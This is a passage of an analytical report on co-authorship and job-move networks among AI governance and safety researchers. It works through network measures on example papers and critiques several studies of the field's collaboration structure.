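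The companies that reviewed a draft included the developers Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The civil society organisations included the think tanks GovAI, RAND, LawAI, the Carnegie Endowment and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The report also lists individual informal reviewers, without their employers. They include Dafoe, Brundage, Anderljung and Helen Toner of CSET.

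A reviewer can suggest a change, but the writers decide whether to make it. OpenAI's place on the list shows that someone there had a chance to comment, but not that the company liked the result or that its reviewer ever spoke to the one from Google DeepMind. Treating the 18 companies on the list as co-authors would create 153 links between them, including one between the consultancy Deloitte and the South Korean internet company Naver.

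Authorship can also mean less than it seems to. On *Frontier AI Regulation*, people could be listed as authors for giving detailed feedback or taking part in a workshop on a draft, and being listed did not mean endorsing every claim. Reviewers make similar contributions, but a network built only from authors would omit them. The paper had no author from Anthropic, for example, but it thanked Clark for feedback, along with Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy.

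### Joint work in 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is somewhere between a joint paper and a list of people consulted. It came out of a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026, and it recommends research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release and preparing society for failures. Preparing society became a separate priority in 2026 because recent incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

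More than 100 people contributed to the paper. They included two people from Anthropic, one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and at least one from each of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Government contributors came from AISI, the EU's AI Office and the Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, among others, but no American government office is listed. GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had one contributor each.

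The three lead writers worked at Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Two of the other four writing co-ordinators worked for a regulator, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. None of the seven worked for a developer, although the head of the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sat on the steering committee. Government staff therefore had a larger role in writing the report than company staff did. People who contribute to a conference report may draft much of it or very little.

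Many of the same people worked on both international reports. Bengio chaired one and sat on the steering committee of the other. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore report, was also in the other report's writing group. Ben Bucknall, Malcolm Murray, Kwan Yee Ng and Stephen Clare were in that group too, and contributed to the Singapore report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

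Other recent papers had a mix of authors but no officials. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Trager et al., 2025) had authors from Google DeepMind, GovAI, IAPS, the Carnegie Endowment, universities and other institutions. None of the institutions listed is a British, American or EU government office, although the paper is about a series of meetings between governments.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. The priority ranked most important was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. Four of the 12 authors worked at RAND and three at Irregular, a company that tests security for frontier developers and governments. None worked for a government or a main frontier developer, but more than 20 experts, including officials and industry leaders,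 helped to choose and rank the priorities. They probably influenced the paper more than some named authors influence their own papers.

The authors disclosed that several of their recommendations could increase demand for Irregular's services. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether this had affected the method or the conclusions. Readers learn more from such a disclosure than from a list of employers, because they can see what an author's employer stands to gain from particular proposals.

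### Research agreements between AISI and developers

AISI's formal agreements with companies can also lead to joint papers. In December 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on safety research. The company said it would share access to its models, data and ideas, and that the two organisations would publish joint reports. Their topics include monitoring models' reasoning and the emotional, social and economic effects of AI.

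Staff of AISI and Google DeepMind had already worked together on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* five months before the agreement. The agreement probably makes further joint papers more likely, because researchers no longer have to arrange access to company material for each project. It is also firmer evidence of a link between the organisations than the paper, whose authors said they spoke for themselves and not necessarily for their employers.

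*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites AISI's report on testing OpenAI's o1 model before release, and posts in which Anthropic and OpenAI described working with the UK and US institutes on security and safeguards. Testing of this kind can involve weeks of contact between a company's engineers and government researchers without producing a joint paper, so a study of authorship alone could miss some of the closest working relationships.

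The company controls the access that joint research needs, so it matters who decides what the researchers can publish. A company might reasonably ask AISI to remove details that would help an attacker. But if the agreement also let the company delay publication, it could hold back an embarrassing result until after a product launch.

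## How are these networks built and measured?

Researchers build a co-authorship network from a list of papers. Each author is a point, called a node, and a line, called an edge, joins any two people who have written a paper together. Researchers can also use employers as the nodes. The choice matters because authors may fall into separate groups even when their employers form one connected network.

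### Two papers as an example

Two papers that GovAI lists among its 2025 publications show how this happens. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed shared systems for identifying AI agents, supervising them and undoing their mistakes. *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) estimated how exposed different companies' work is to language models.

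The agents paper has eight authors, who form 28 pairs, and the firms paper has five, who form 10. Nobody co-wrote both papers, so the network has 13 people and 38 edges out of a possible 78. It has two components, which are sets of people who can all reach one another along edges. The larger one contains 62% of the people.

| Paper | Institution | Authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | GovAI | Alan Chan, Markus Anderljung |
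| Agents | Australian National University (ANU) | Elija Perrier, Seth Lazar |
| Agents | Harvard | Kevin Wei |
| Agents | Oxford | Sihao Huang |
| Agents | Cambridge | Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Agents | Johns Hopkins | Gillian Hadfield |
| Firms | OpenAI | Tyna Eloundou, Pamela Mishkin |
| Firms | GovAI | Sam Manning |
| Firms | University of Pennsylvania | Daniel Rock |

The table leaves out Benjamin Labaschin because the firms paper's catalogue entry doesn't give authors' employers. The other affiliations for that paper come from a conference programme and, for Manning, from GovAI's website.

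With institutions as nodes, the same papers produce eight nodes, 18 edges and a single component. GovAI appears on both papers, so it connects OpenAI to Oxford even though nobody from OpenAI wrote anything with anybody from Oxford. Labaschin's employer, whatever it was, would belong to the same component because it would share a paper with GovAI.

Researchers call the largest component a giant component when it contains most of the nodes. One forms easily when the nodes are institutions, because two employees of a think tank or large university can link their separate groups of co-authors even if they work on unrelated subjects and have never met. A giant component of institutions is therefore weak evidence that people in a field know each other.

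### Brokers

Suppose Anderljung and Manning had also written a paper together, with no other authors. That paper would add one edge and join all 13 people into one component.

It would also make the two men brokers, people who connect groups with few other links between them. The usual measure is betweenness centrality, the share of shortest paths between other people that run through a given person. Leaving out either man, the network has 12 people and 66 pairs. Anderljung's seven co-authors on the agents paper can reach the firms paper's five authors only through him, so he is on the shortest path for 35 of the 66 pairs, or 0.53. Manning is on the path between his four co-authors and the agents paper's eight authors, which makes 32 of 66, or 0.48, and everyone else scores zero.

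Before the hypothetical paper was added, Anderljung and Manning also scored zero. A betweenness ranking can therefore depend on one short paper, and a researcher who missed it would see no individual brokers. Among institutions, GovAI is a broker even without that paper. It links five universities to OpenAI and Pennsylvania, so it lies between 10 of the 21 pairs of other institutions.

### How much each edge counts

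The network so far treats all edges as equal, but a paper's only two authors probably worked together more closely than two people on a list of 44. The physicist Mark Newman addressed this in *Who is the best connected scientist?* by assuming that each author of a paper divides their time equally among the others. A paper with n authors adds 1/(n−1) to the edge between each pair, and a pair's total weight is the sum over all the papers they share. The weights of a person's edges add up to the number of papers they have written with others, however long the author lists.

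*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students at Columbia University, uses 1/√(n−1) instead. It calls this Newman's weighting, but Newman's formula has no square root. The relative difference between the two weights grows with the number of authors on a paper.

| Authors | Pairs | Weight per pair, 1/(n−1) | Whole paper | Weight per pair, 1/√(n−1) | Whole paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
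| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.14 | 4 | 0.38 | 10.6 |
| 44 | 946 | 0.02 | 22 | 0.15 | 144 |

Without weights, a paper with 44 authors counts 34 times as much as the agents paper. The square root reduces that to 14 times, and Newman's formula to 5.5. The square root therefore only partly achieves the study's aim of stopping papers with many authors from overwhelming the network. It may still be reasonable, since people might spend more time on a paper with many authors than on one with few, but the study doesn't give this reason.

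Weights also change who is close to whom. Newman defined the distance between two co-authors as one divided by the weight of their edge. Chan and Wei are 7 apart on the agents paper, while Anderljung and Manning would be 1 apart on their hypothetical paper. Two people whose only joint paper has 44 authors are 43 apart. If each had also written a two-author paper with the same third person, the route through that person would be only 2 long, which is shorter than the direct route even though it has more steps.

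In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) weighted edges by the number of papers two people had written together and ignored how many authors each paper had, so one joint paper puts two people at a distance of 1 whether it has two authors or 44.

Edges between institutions need a different formula, because several people from each may sign the same paper. The Columbia students used ln(1 + A×B), where A and B are the numbers of authors from the two institutions. On the agents paper, GovAI and ANU have two authors each, so their edge has a weight of 1.61. Harvard and Oxford have one each, so their edge has a weight of 0.69. The formula doesn't reduce the weight of papers with long author lists, so a paper with many authors from many institutions still creates many strong links.

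### Well-connected neighbours

Eigenvector centrality gives a high score to nodes whose neighbours also have high scores. A computer can start by giving everyone the same score, then repeatedly replace each person's score with the sum of their neighbours' scores, each multiplied by the weight of the connecting edge if the edges are weighted. After each round it scales the scores so that the highest is 1, and it stops when they settle. The final scores satisfy λxᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ, where xᵢ is person i's score, Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j, and λ is the largest number for which the equation has a solution other than all zeros.

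The scores below are for the network that includes the hypothetical paper.

| Author | Betweenness | Eigenvector, no weights | Eigenvector, Newman's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderljung | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Manning | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Each other author of the agents paper | 0 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Each other author of the firms paper | 0 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

Without weights, Wei's score is almost six times Manning's, only because Wei's paper had more authors. With Newman's weights, Manning has the highest score. Both columns use the same papers, so a claim like "universities dominate eigenvector centrality" means little unless readers know how the researchers weighted the edges.

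### Links between nodes of the same kind

Homophily is the share of edges that join nodes of the same kind. The eight institutions are six universities, one think tank and one developer. Of the 18 edges, 10 join two universities, so homophily is 56%.

That sounds like a preference for working with one's own kind, but most of these institutions are universities, so many of the edges would join two universities anyway. Assortativity corrects for this:

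r = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

To get the expected share, researchers count the ends of all the edges, find the fraction belonging to each kind of institution, then square the fractions and add them up. The 18 edges have 36 ends, of which 27 belong to universities, seven to GovAI and two to OpenAI. The expected share is 60%, slightly more than the observed 56%, and r is −0.12. A value of 1 would mean that every edge joined two institutions of the same kind, and a value near zero means the kind of institution makes little difference. The network therefore has majority homophily but slightly negative assortativity.

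The clustering coefficient measures how often two people who share a co-author have also written together. Researchers count every case in which one person has two co-authors, then find the share in which those two have written together. For the agents and firms papers alone, the coefficient is 1, because everyone on a paper is linked to everyone else on it. The hypothetical paper adds 11 cases in which the two have not written together, such as Chan and Manning, whose only shared co-author is Anderljung. This lowers the coefficient to 198/209, or 0.95.

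A single paper with three authors can produce clustering, so a high clustering coefficient need not mean that a group of people keep working together. But long author lists don't fully explain high clustering. *Convexity in scientific collaboration networks* (2018), which summarises several of Newman's studies, reports that computer science had fewer authors per paper than biomedicine or physics but the highest clustering coefficient. In *The structure of scientific collaboration networks*, Newman found that short chains of acquaintances link most scientists, so short paths in AI governance would not be unusual.

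### Comparing a network with chance

A null model is a randomised version of the network. Researchers create many of them and check how often a measured value is at least as high as in the real network. The two common types each hold a different part of the network fixed.

Shuffling labels leaves every edge in place but randomly reassigns the institutions' kinds. In the example, the labels "think tank" and "developer" can land on any two of the eight institutions, which gives 28 possible pairs. For 13 of those pairs, at least 10 edges join two universities, as in the real network. Random labels therefore produce homophily at least as high as the observed 56% in 46% of cases, so the observed figure is no evidence of a preference.

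Rewiring keeps the labels in place but changes the edges. It takes two edges, say Harvard–Oxford and OpenAI–Pennsylvania, and swaps their ends to make Harvard–OpenAI and Oxford–Pennsylvania. Every institution keeps the same number of edges, so the test shows whether the pattern arises merely because some institutions have more links than others. In this small network, rewiring can produce 20 alternatives, and all of them have exactly 10 edges between universities. The homophily therefore follows entirely from how many edges each institution has. The slightly negative assortativity isn't meaningful either, because its formula allows for impossible edges, such as one from a university to itself.

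A real network can be rearranged in too many ways to list, so researchers take a random sample of the arrangements. Roytburg and Miller ran each null model 1,000 times on their data about AI safety and AI ethics researchers and reported the fraction of random networks that had a higher value than the real one. If that fraction is tiny, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't show whether people prefer to work with people like themselves, attend different conferences or depend on different funders.

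Rewiring also breaks up papers. The agents paper linked its eight authors all at once, but rewiring treats the 28 edges between them as if each had formed separately. The random networks therefore tend to have less clustering than real papers would create. To test for clustering, it is better to reassign authors to papers while keeping the length of each author list and the number of papers each person wrote fixed.

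### Networks of job moves

In a network of job moves, organisations are the nodes and people are the edges between them. Each edge has a direction and a date, which co-authorship edges lack. Without directions, the network would show Elizabeth Kelly's move from the US institute to Anthropic in early 2025 and Collin Burns's move from Anthropic to the renamed institute in April 2026 as identical links.

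The dates of moves limit what information can pass along a path. Kelly could have taken knowledge of the institute to Anthropic, but nothing Burns learned as director could have reached Anthropic through her, because she left the institute 14 months before he arrived. Betweenness in a personnel network should therefore count only paths whose moves are in chronological order. Rewiring can also preserve the direction of moves, by giving people new destinations while keeping the numbers who joined and left each organisation the same.

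The size of each organisation also matters. One departure is about 6% of GovAI's 17-person research team but a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's staff. Dividing moves by staff numbers gives a rate, which allows a fairer comparison than a raw count, although many organisations don't publish the size of the relevant team.

Huang's career shows how the two kinds of network differ. He listed Oxford as his affiliation on the agents paper, then worked at the White House science office and later at Anthropic. In a personnel network, his moves appear as two arrows, one from Oxford to the White House and one from the White House to Anthropic, and neither involves GovAI. In a co-authorship network, he links GovAI to Oxford, the White House or Anthropic, depending on the date the researcher uses to determine his employer.

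Rajkumar also joined Anthropic after writing the agents paper. If he still works there, a researcher who uses current employers would count two authors each for GovAI and Anthropic. The Columbia students' formula would then give the edge between them a weight of 1.61, as high as any on the paper, even though none of the authors worked for Anthropic when the paper came out. A study that uses current employers should therefore describe such links as former collaborations.

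### Where career data comes from

Researchers reconstruct careers from four main sources. Employers' biographies are usually reliable about a person's current job but often leave out dates and unflattering episodes. LinkedIn profiles usually supply the dates, though their owners may leave gaps. Official disclosures are more dependable but mostly cover senior people. Staff lists show who works somewhere on a given day, and researchers can compare archived copies to see who joined or left between them.

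Commercial databases combine many online profiles. Labaschin and colleagues used a database from Revelio Labs to estimate how many people each company employed in each occupation. Such data is better suited to large totals than to small groups, where one wrong entry can create or remove an apparent flow of staff between organizations.

Sources can disagree about where one person has worked, as they do for Sam Manning. GovAI's *Sam Manning* says he previously did research at OpenAI. The Org's *Sam Manning*, a profile on a website that publishes organisation charts, lists him at the research organisation OpenResearch from 2018 until he joined GovAI in March 2024, and doesn't mention OpenAI. The American Economic Association's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a conference programme from January 2025, still listed him at OpenAI. All three could be partly right if he worked with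 OpenAI while employed elsewhere and the programme used his affiliation from when he co-wrote the paper it lists.

### Errors that change the map

Using that old affiliation would undo the main result of the worked example. If a researcher took Manning's employer from the conference programme, the firms paper would have no known GovAI author, and the institutions would split into two components, one with six members and the other with only OpenAI and Pennsylvania.

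People with two affiliations cause the opposite problem. Manning is also a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and Rock co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses use AI, according to his speaker profile on OpenAI's forum. Including these second posts would expand the network from eight institutions and 18 edges to 10 institutions and 25 edges. One of the new edges would join the foundation to Workhelix, although the two men may not have worked on the paper in those roles. Some researchers count half a person at each employer, which weakens such edges but doesn't remove them.

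Affiliations can depend on where a researcher finds the paper. The Carnegie Endowment republished the agents paper in May 2025 as Lazar, Chan and colleagues (2025), listing Lazar first and describing him as a Carnegie scholar instead of an ANU academic. Software that collected both copies might count the paper twice and add Carnegie to the network. Chan and colleagues also posted several versions of the paper between 17 January and 19 June 2025, and an author could change jobs between versions.

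The choice of papers probably has the largest effect on the results. The Columbia students selected 200 papers by hand, starting with well-known ones and adding others from social media, online forums, Google Scholar and four expert reading lists. They aimed to represent what people in AI safety regard as essential reading. Commenters objected that the sample would miss many of the roughly 185 papers to which one fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed. One suggested that universities might look central because such programmes borrow mentors from elsewhere. The students agreed that this was possible and added that fellows may list their university instead of the programme that supported the work.

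Roytburg and Miller chose papers more systematically. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 216 keywords and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. Other researchers can repeat this more easily than a hand selection. But it could give a misleading picture of AI governance because it leaves out most think-tank reports and the firms paper, which appeared in an economics journal.

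They then removed everyone with only one paper in the sample, leaving 4,564 of 20,690 authors, because they thought the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse. The same rule would remove all 13 people on the agents and firms papers. If the hypothetical paper existed, only Anderljung and Manning would remain, joined by a single link. The rule suits a study of established researchers but would leave out many newcomers and officials who have signed only one paper.

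The UK and EU bodies name few of their junior staff, so a network built from public sources includes mainly their leaders and the researchers who publish. Sampling more papers would not add evaluators who never author one.

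## What have co-authorship studies found?

Almost all the authors in one sample of AI safety papers belong to a single connected network. In the wider field, however, people who work on AI safety write mostly with each other, as do people who work on AI ethics. Company researchers and university researchers also write together much less often than expected by chance. These studies covered mainly technical research. There doesn't appear to be a network study of AI governance papers, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss.

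### One network of safety authors

*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by Columbia students, uses co-authorship networks built from 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected component, so a chain of joint papers links at least nine in ten pairs of authors. One component also contained 95.6% of the institutions.

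The students' way of choosing papers probably raised this figure. They found some by searching Google Scholar for the work of prominent researchers. A paper found that way is likely to share an author with one already in the sample, which connects its other authors to the component. Roytburg and Miller used conference papers partly because they thought searching through authors' connections would distort a network study.

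Within the component, university and company authors formed separate clusters. Fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had changed jobs in mid-career, while a minority were students who had left university after their first papers. This study comes closer than the others to measuring how personnel moves affect co-authorship.

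If the students' percentages are right, the group above the 75th percentile had only about 300 members, or 17% of the 1,815 authors. A full quarter would be about 454 people, and 60% of them would be 272, but 10% of all authors is only 181. The group was probably smaller because more than three-quarters of authors had zero betweenness, which would make the 75th percentile zero and leave only authors with positive scores above it. Anyone with just one paper in the sample scores zero, because their co-authors all have direct links to one another.

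This would also explain part of the result, because an author needs at least two papers to score above zero, and someone with several papers has more chances to list different employers. The students found the same pattern at every threshold they tried, but a fairer test would compare people who had written the same number of papers. The network also combines 11 years of work, so someone who moved from a university to a company in 2018 still connects the two groups, even if they had no further contact with their old colleagues.

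Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the most papers in the sample, but elite universities had the highest eigenvector centrality. The students called the developers "surprisingly insular". A paper written within one company adds to the company's total but creates no link to another institution, so developers that publish much of their work alone would rank low in centrality. A few papers with authors from many universities could widen the gap between universities and developers.

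Even the developers' lead in output depends on the sample. *The state of global AI safety research*, by ETO, a data project at the think tank CSET, used a much broader definition of safety and covered about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. The largest producers included Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, and Google came first only among highly cited articles.

The students also calculated an assortativity of 0.087 for types of institution, which is close to the zero expected by chance. They thought this supported their view that collaboration between different kinds of institution holds the field together. But papers from a single institution create no links between institutions, so the coefficient presumably excludes them. It suggests that the type of institution made little difference when institutions wrote together, but it doesn't show how often they did so. The students reported no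 null model, so readers can't tell whether 0.087 is more than chance would give.

### Objections to the sample

Readers of the students' post mostly objected to the choice of papers. One estimated that adding the papers listed on the websites of fellowship programmes such as MATS would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another suggested lowering the standard for including papers and checking how much the results changed.

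A third reader also wanted a citation network. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, had about 5,000 citations, so a citation network would show a much larger field than the one the students had chosen.

The students said they would check how many of the authors with several affiliations were mentors, to see whether fellowships had made universities look too central. They planned to try a larger sample eventually, but had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they feared it would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. Anna Thieser, one of the students, replied that every hand-picked sample reflects opinions. She defended co-authorship as easier to interpret than citations, because new papers have had less time to collect citations and a citation may be critical.

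The students promised a second post with corrected networks, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for an August 2026 conference session, is the closest thing to it. The abstract repeats the claim that people with mixed credentials connect universities and companies, but gives no new figures. It probably comes from the same project, because Thieser and Gil Eyal gave a talk with almost the same title in March 2025 (Stanford PACS, *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series*, 2025).

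### Safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers study harms such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy, while AI safety researchers work to keep advanced systems reliable and under control. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller published a study of how often the two groups write together. Of the 6,442 conference papers they examined, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. These mixed papers made up only 9.5% of the total, but 51% of authors with at least two papers were classed as mixed.

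One study found that 83.1% of the links between authors joined people in the same group. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher because a link between the two groups counts once in the overall total but is included in both groups' figures. This homophily was significantly higher than in either null model.

It is unclear which authors the 83.1% describes. Roytburg and Miller describe the links as joining people "exclusively focused" on one subject, but then homophily would have to be 100%, because a paper written by a safety author and an ethics author together would make at least one of them a mixed author. The three percentages are exactly consistent if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, which leaves no links to mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller may have put each mixed author in the closer group.

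If they did, about 51% of links would fall within groups by chance, and the assortativity would be about 0.66. That is far higher than the Columbia students' 0.087, but they compared types of institution, not research subjects.

Some of this separation comes from the method. The same papers create the links and determine the authors' labels, so co-authors are more likely to get the same label. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to people's own papers.

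Roytburg and Miller also built a network that mostly avoids this problem. Its nodes are papers, and two papers are linked if they share an author. Each paper's label comes from its own keywords, regardless of who wrote it. Homophily in this network was 71.2%, which implies an assortativity of about 0.40. Authors tend to keep to one subject, but the division looks weaker than in the author network.

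The labels are rough. The safety keywords included general terms such as "testing", "validation" and "honesty", so a paper on gender bias that mentioned validation could count as mixed. When the researchers tested the keywords on papers they had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. A language model then removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined which group each remaining paper belonged to.

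Roytburg and Miller blamed the divide partly on separate conferences, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) provides some support for this. It found that 97.1% of safety papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared at mainstream AI conferences and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences in the study. But 836 of the 1,213 ethics papers from 2025, or 69%, appeared at mainstream conferences. By then, both groups were submitting much of their work to the same conferences, so separate conferences can explain only part of the divide.

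### How much depends on a few people?

Roytburg and Miller also tested whether a few people account for most of the connections between safety and ethics researchers. They found that the top 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. The null models produced a similar concentration.

| Network | Paths through the top 1% | Paths through the top 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
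| Real network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Shuffled labels | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Rewired links | 38.3% | 77.0% |

When the labels were shuffled, making the two groups meaningless, the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the paths between them. These authors would be on many of the shortest paths between almost any two groups.

Rewiring, which keeps only each person's number of links, still produces 38.3%. Very roughly, 38 of the 58 percentage points arise because some people have far more co-authors than others. Another 15 come from how the links are arranged, for example in research teams, and only five come from the divide between safety and ethics. Those five points are statistically significant, so the divide probably adds some concentration, but most of the concentration would exist without it.

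The researchers called the connections between the groups extremely fragile. After they removed the 100 authors with the most co-authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to zero. It also fell to zero in both null models, probably because those 100 authors included most of the original top 1%.

The top 5% provide a better test. When Roytburg and Miller removed 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. The share fell least in the real network, yet they wrote that this network deteriorated much faster than the null models. A lower share also means only that a larger proportion of the remaining paths run through other people, and the published figures don't show how many paths disappeared.

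The distances between authors are better evidence of a divide. The table shows the share of author pairs connected by a chain of joint papers within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the cross-group pairs, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, about a fifth lower than the 21.5% expected with shuffled labels, so the divide makes it harder to get from one group to the other. But a safety author and an ethics author were more likely to be within five steps of each other than two ethics authors were, because safety authors are more closely connected overall. Within seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group was only one percentage point and no longer statistically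 significant.

### Companies and universities

The safety and ethics study didn't compare employers, but Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) did so for AI research as a whole in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. They collected 127,065 preprints (papers posted online before or instead of formal publication) from 2021 to 2025. They used a language model to classify each paper as university, company, mixed or unknown, based on affiliations and email addresses.

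They divided the actual share of mixed papers by the share expected if authors teamed up at random, so a result of 1 would match chance. If a fraction *a* of authors work at universities and the rest at companies, a paper with *k* randomly chosen authors is mixed with probability 1 − *a*ᵏ − (1 − *a*)ᵏ. Their data imply that *a* is about 0.72, so about 81% of papers with five authors would be mixed by chance. In most months, only 15% to 25% of all papers were mixed.

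The monthly results typically ranged from 0.23 to 0.37. The researchers couldn't classify 37% of the papers from 2025, so they checked 50 unclassified papers from each year by hand and used the results to estimate the rest. This raised the range to between 0.33 and 0.47, still less than half of what chance would produce. There was no lasting upward trend over the five years.

Random teams are an unrealistic comparison, because people usually write with colleagues, students and friends. Two universities in different cities would probably also produce far fewer joint papers than chance predicts. The index therefore can't show that it is especially hard for companies and universities to collaborate. It is more useful for comparing years or subjects. By this measure, collaboration rose slightly in human–computer interaction but showed no clear trend in machine learning or computational linguistics.

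In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety and reliability research from five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with that from six American universities. Their sample contained 1,178 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They reported "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups but gave no figure. They also noted that academics constantly move to company research teams and back, so job moves may connect the two groups more than joint papers do.

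Strauss and colleagues used a language model to sort each paper into one of eight categories. Most of the companies' work was on testing models and on alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend. Policy and governance remained a low priority throughout, though they showed this in a chart without stating the share. Their headline figure of 4% is the proportion of company papers on risks from models in use, such as misinformation and errors in medicine or finance, not on policy.

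The policy category probably misses some relevant work. The researchers gave each paper only one category, so a paper on how regulators should test models might count as testing rather than policy. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, they included only papers whose title or abstract mentioned language models or similar terms, so a paper about controlling chip exports might not qualify.

### How one component can contain separate groups

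More than 95% of authors can belong to one component even if most links are within groups, because a component shows only that a path exists between two people, not how many paths there are or how long they are. Suppose there are two groups of 50 people, and everyone has written with everyone else in their own group but with nobody in the other. If one person from each group then wrote a paper together, all 100 people would belong to one component, but 2,450 of the 2,451 links would still be within a group.

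The studies also divide people in different ways, such as by type of employer or by subject. Suppose Anthropic and Oxford publish a paper on controlling AI agents, while Google and Stanford publish one on racial bias. Each paper connects a company to a university, but neither connects safety researchers to ethics researchers. A network can therefore be mixed by type of employer but strongly divided by subject.

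The finding that companies and universities rarely write papers together seems harder to reconcile with the low assortativity the Columbia students found. The results probably differ because Maganur and Kejriwal counted papers from a single institution, which lower their index, but these papers add no links to the students' network of institutions. The students also chose prominent safety papers, which may be more likely than ordinary AI papers to have authors from several kinds of institution.

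In the students' network of individual authors, papers from a single company do link authors, but only to their colleagues. This could explain why company and university authors formed separate clusters even though the type of institution had little effect on links between institutions.

### What the studies leave out

None of the four samples covers much of the writing that officials use when they make AI policy.

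| Study | Source of papers | Policy writing it probably misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *What holds AI safety together?* | Reading lists, forums, social media and Google Scholar | Reports that AI safety researchers don't regard as essential |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 academic conferences | Almost all think-tank and government reports |
| Maganur and Kejriwal | AI preprints | Reports that organisations publish only on their own websites |
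| Strauss and colleagues | A research database and two developers' websites | Work with no author at the 11 institutions |

Co-authorship studies based on conference papers may miss a large part of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 600 full-time jobs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, which presumably includes most governance jobs. Many people in non-technical jobs may never write a conference paper.

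The studies can also misclassify the governance papers they do include. Roytburg and Miller treated "AI governance" and "AI regulation" as ethics keywords but "dual-use AI" and "AI arms race" as safety keywords. A paper on regulating dangerous models could therefore count as mixed, and its authors might look like brokers between safety and ethics only because of the keyword lists. By contrast, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) takes some of its AI safety papers from GovAI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). That sample comes closer to covering governance, but it combines these organisations' work with technical papers from developers and universities.

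The preprint study has no category for governments or think tanks. Maganur and Kejriwal told the language model to count government laboratories as academic, so a joint paper by AISI and Google DeepMind would probably count as a collaboration between a university and a company. When affiliations were unclear, the model used email addresses and treated those ending in .ai as commercial. GovAI's web address ends in .ai, so the model could have classified it as a company.

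Adding policy reports could make the network more fragmented or more connected. Many think-tank reports have only one or two authors, often from the same organisation, and would add small, separate components. Large consultations would link more organisations. For example, counting every contributor to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* as a co-author would link the EU's AI Office, AISI, GovAI and IAPS.

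Government documents are harder to add to a co-authorship network because many name a department but not the officials who wrote them. Private advice, such as GovAI's comments on companies' draft safety policies, does not appear in the network, although it may affect policy more than a published paper does.

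## How tightly clustered is AI policy expertise?

Calling AI policy expertise "tightly clustered" can mean that a few employers have most of the experts, that people keep moving between the same employers, that the same people write together, that experts share funders and training, or that they hold similar views. Any of these could be true without the others. The evidence is best for shared funding, at least among American and British think tanks. Experts work for more employers than "clustered" suggests. Nobody seems to have measured what share of experts move between the same employers, because records of job moves leave out people who stayed put.

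### How many experts there are and who employs them

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated roughly 500 non-technical jobs in policy, governance and advocacy, and its table accounts for 489 of them at 45 organisations. The author made an intuitive guess at each organisation's number after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications.

| Organisation | Estimated full-time jobs | Share of the 489 |
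| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | 50 | 10% |
| GovAI | 40 | 8% |
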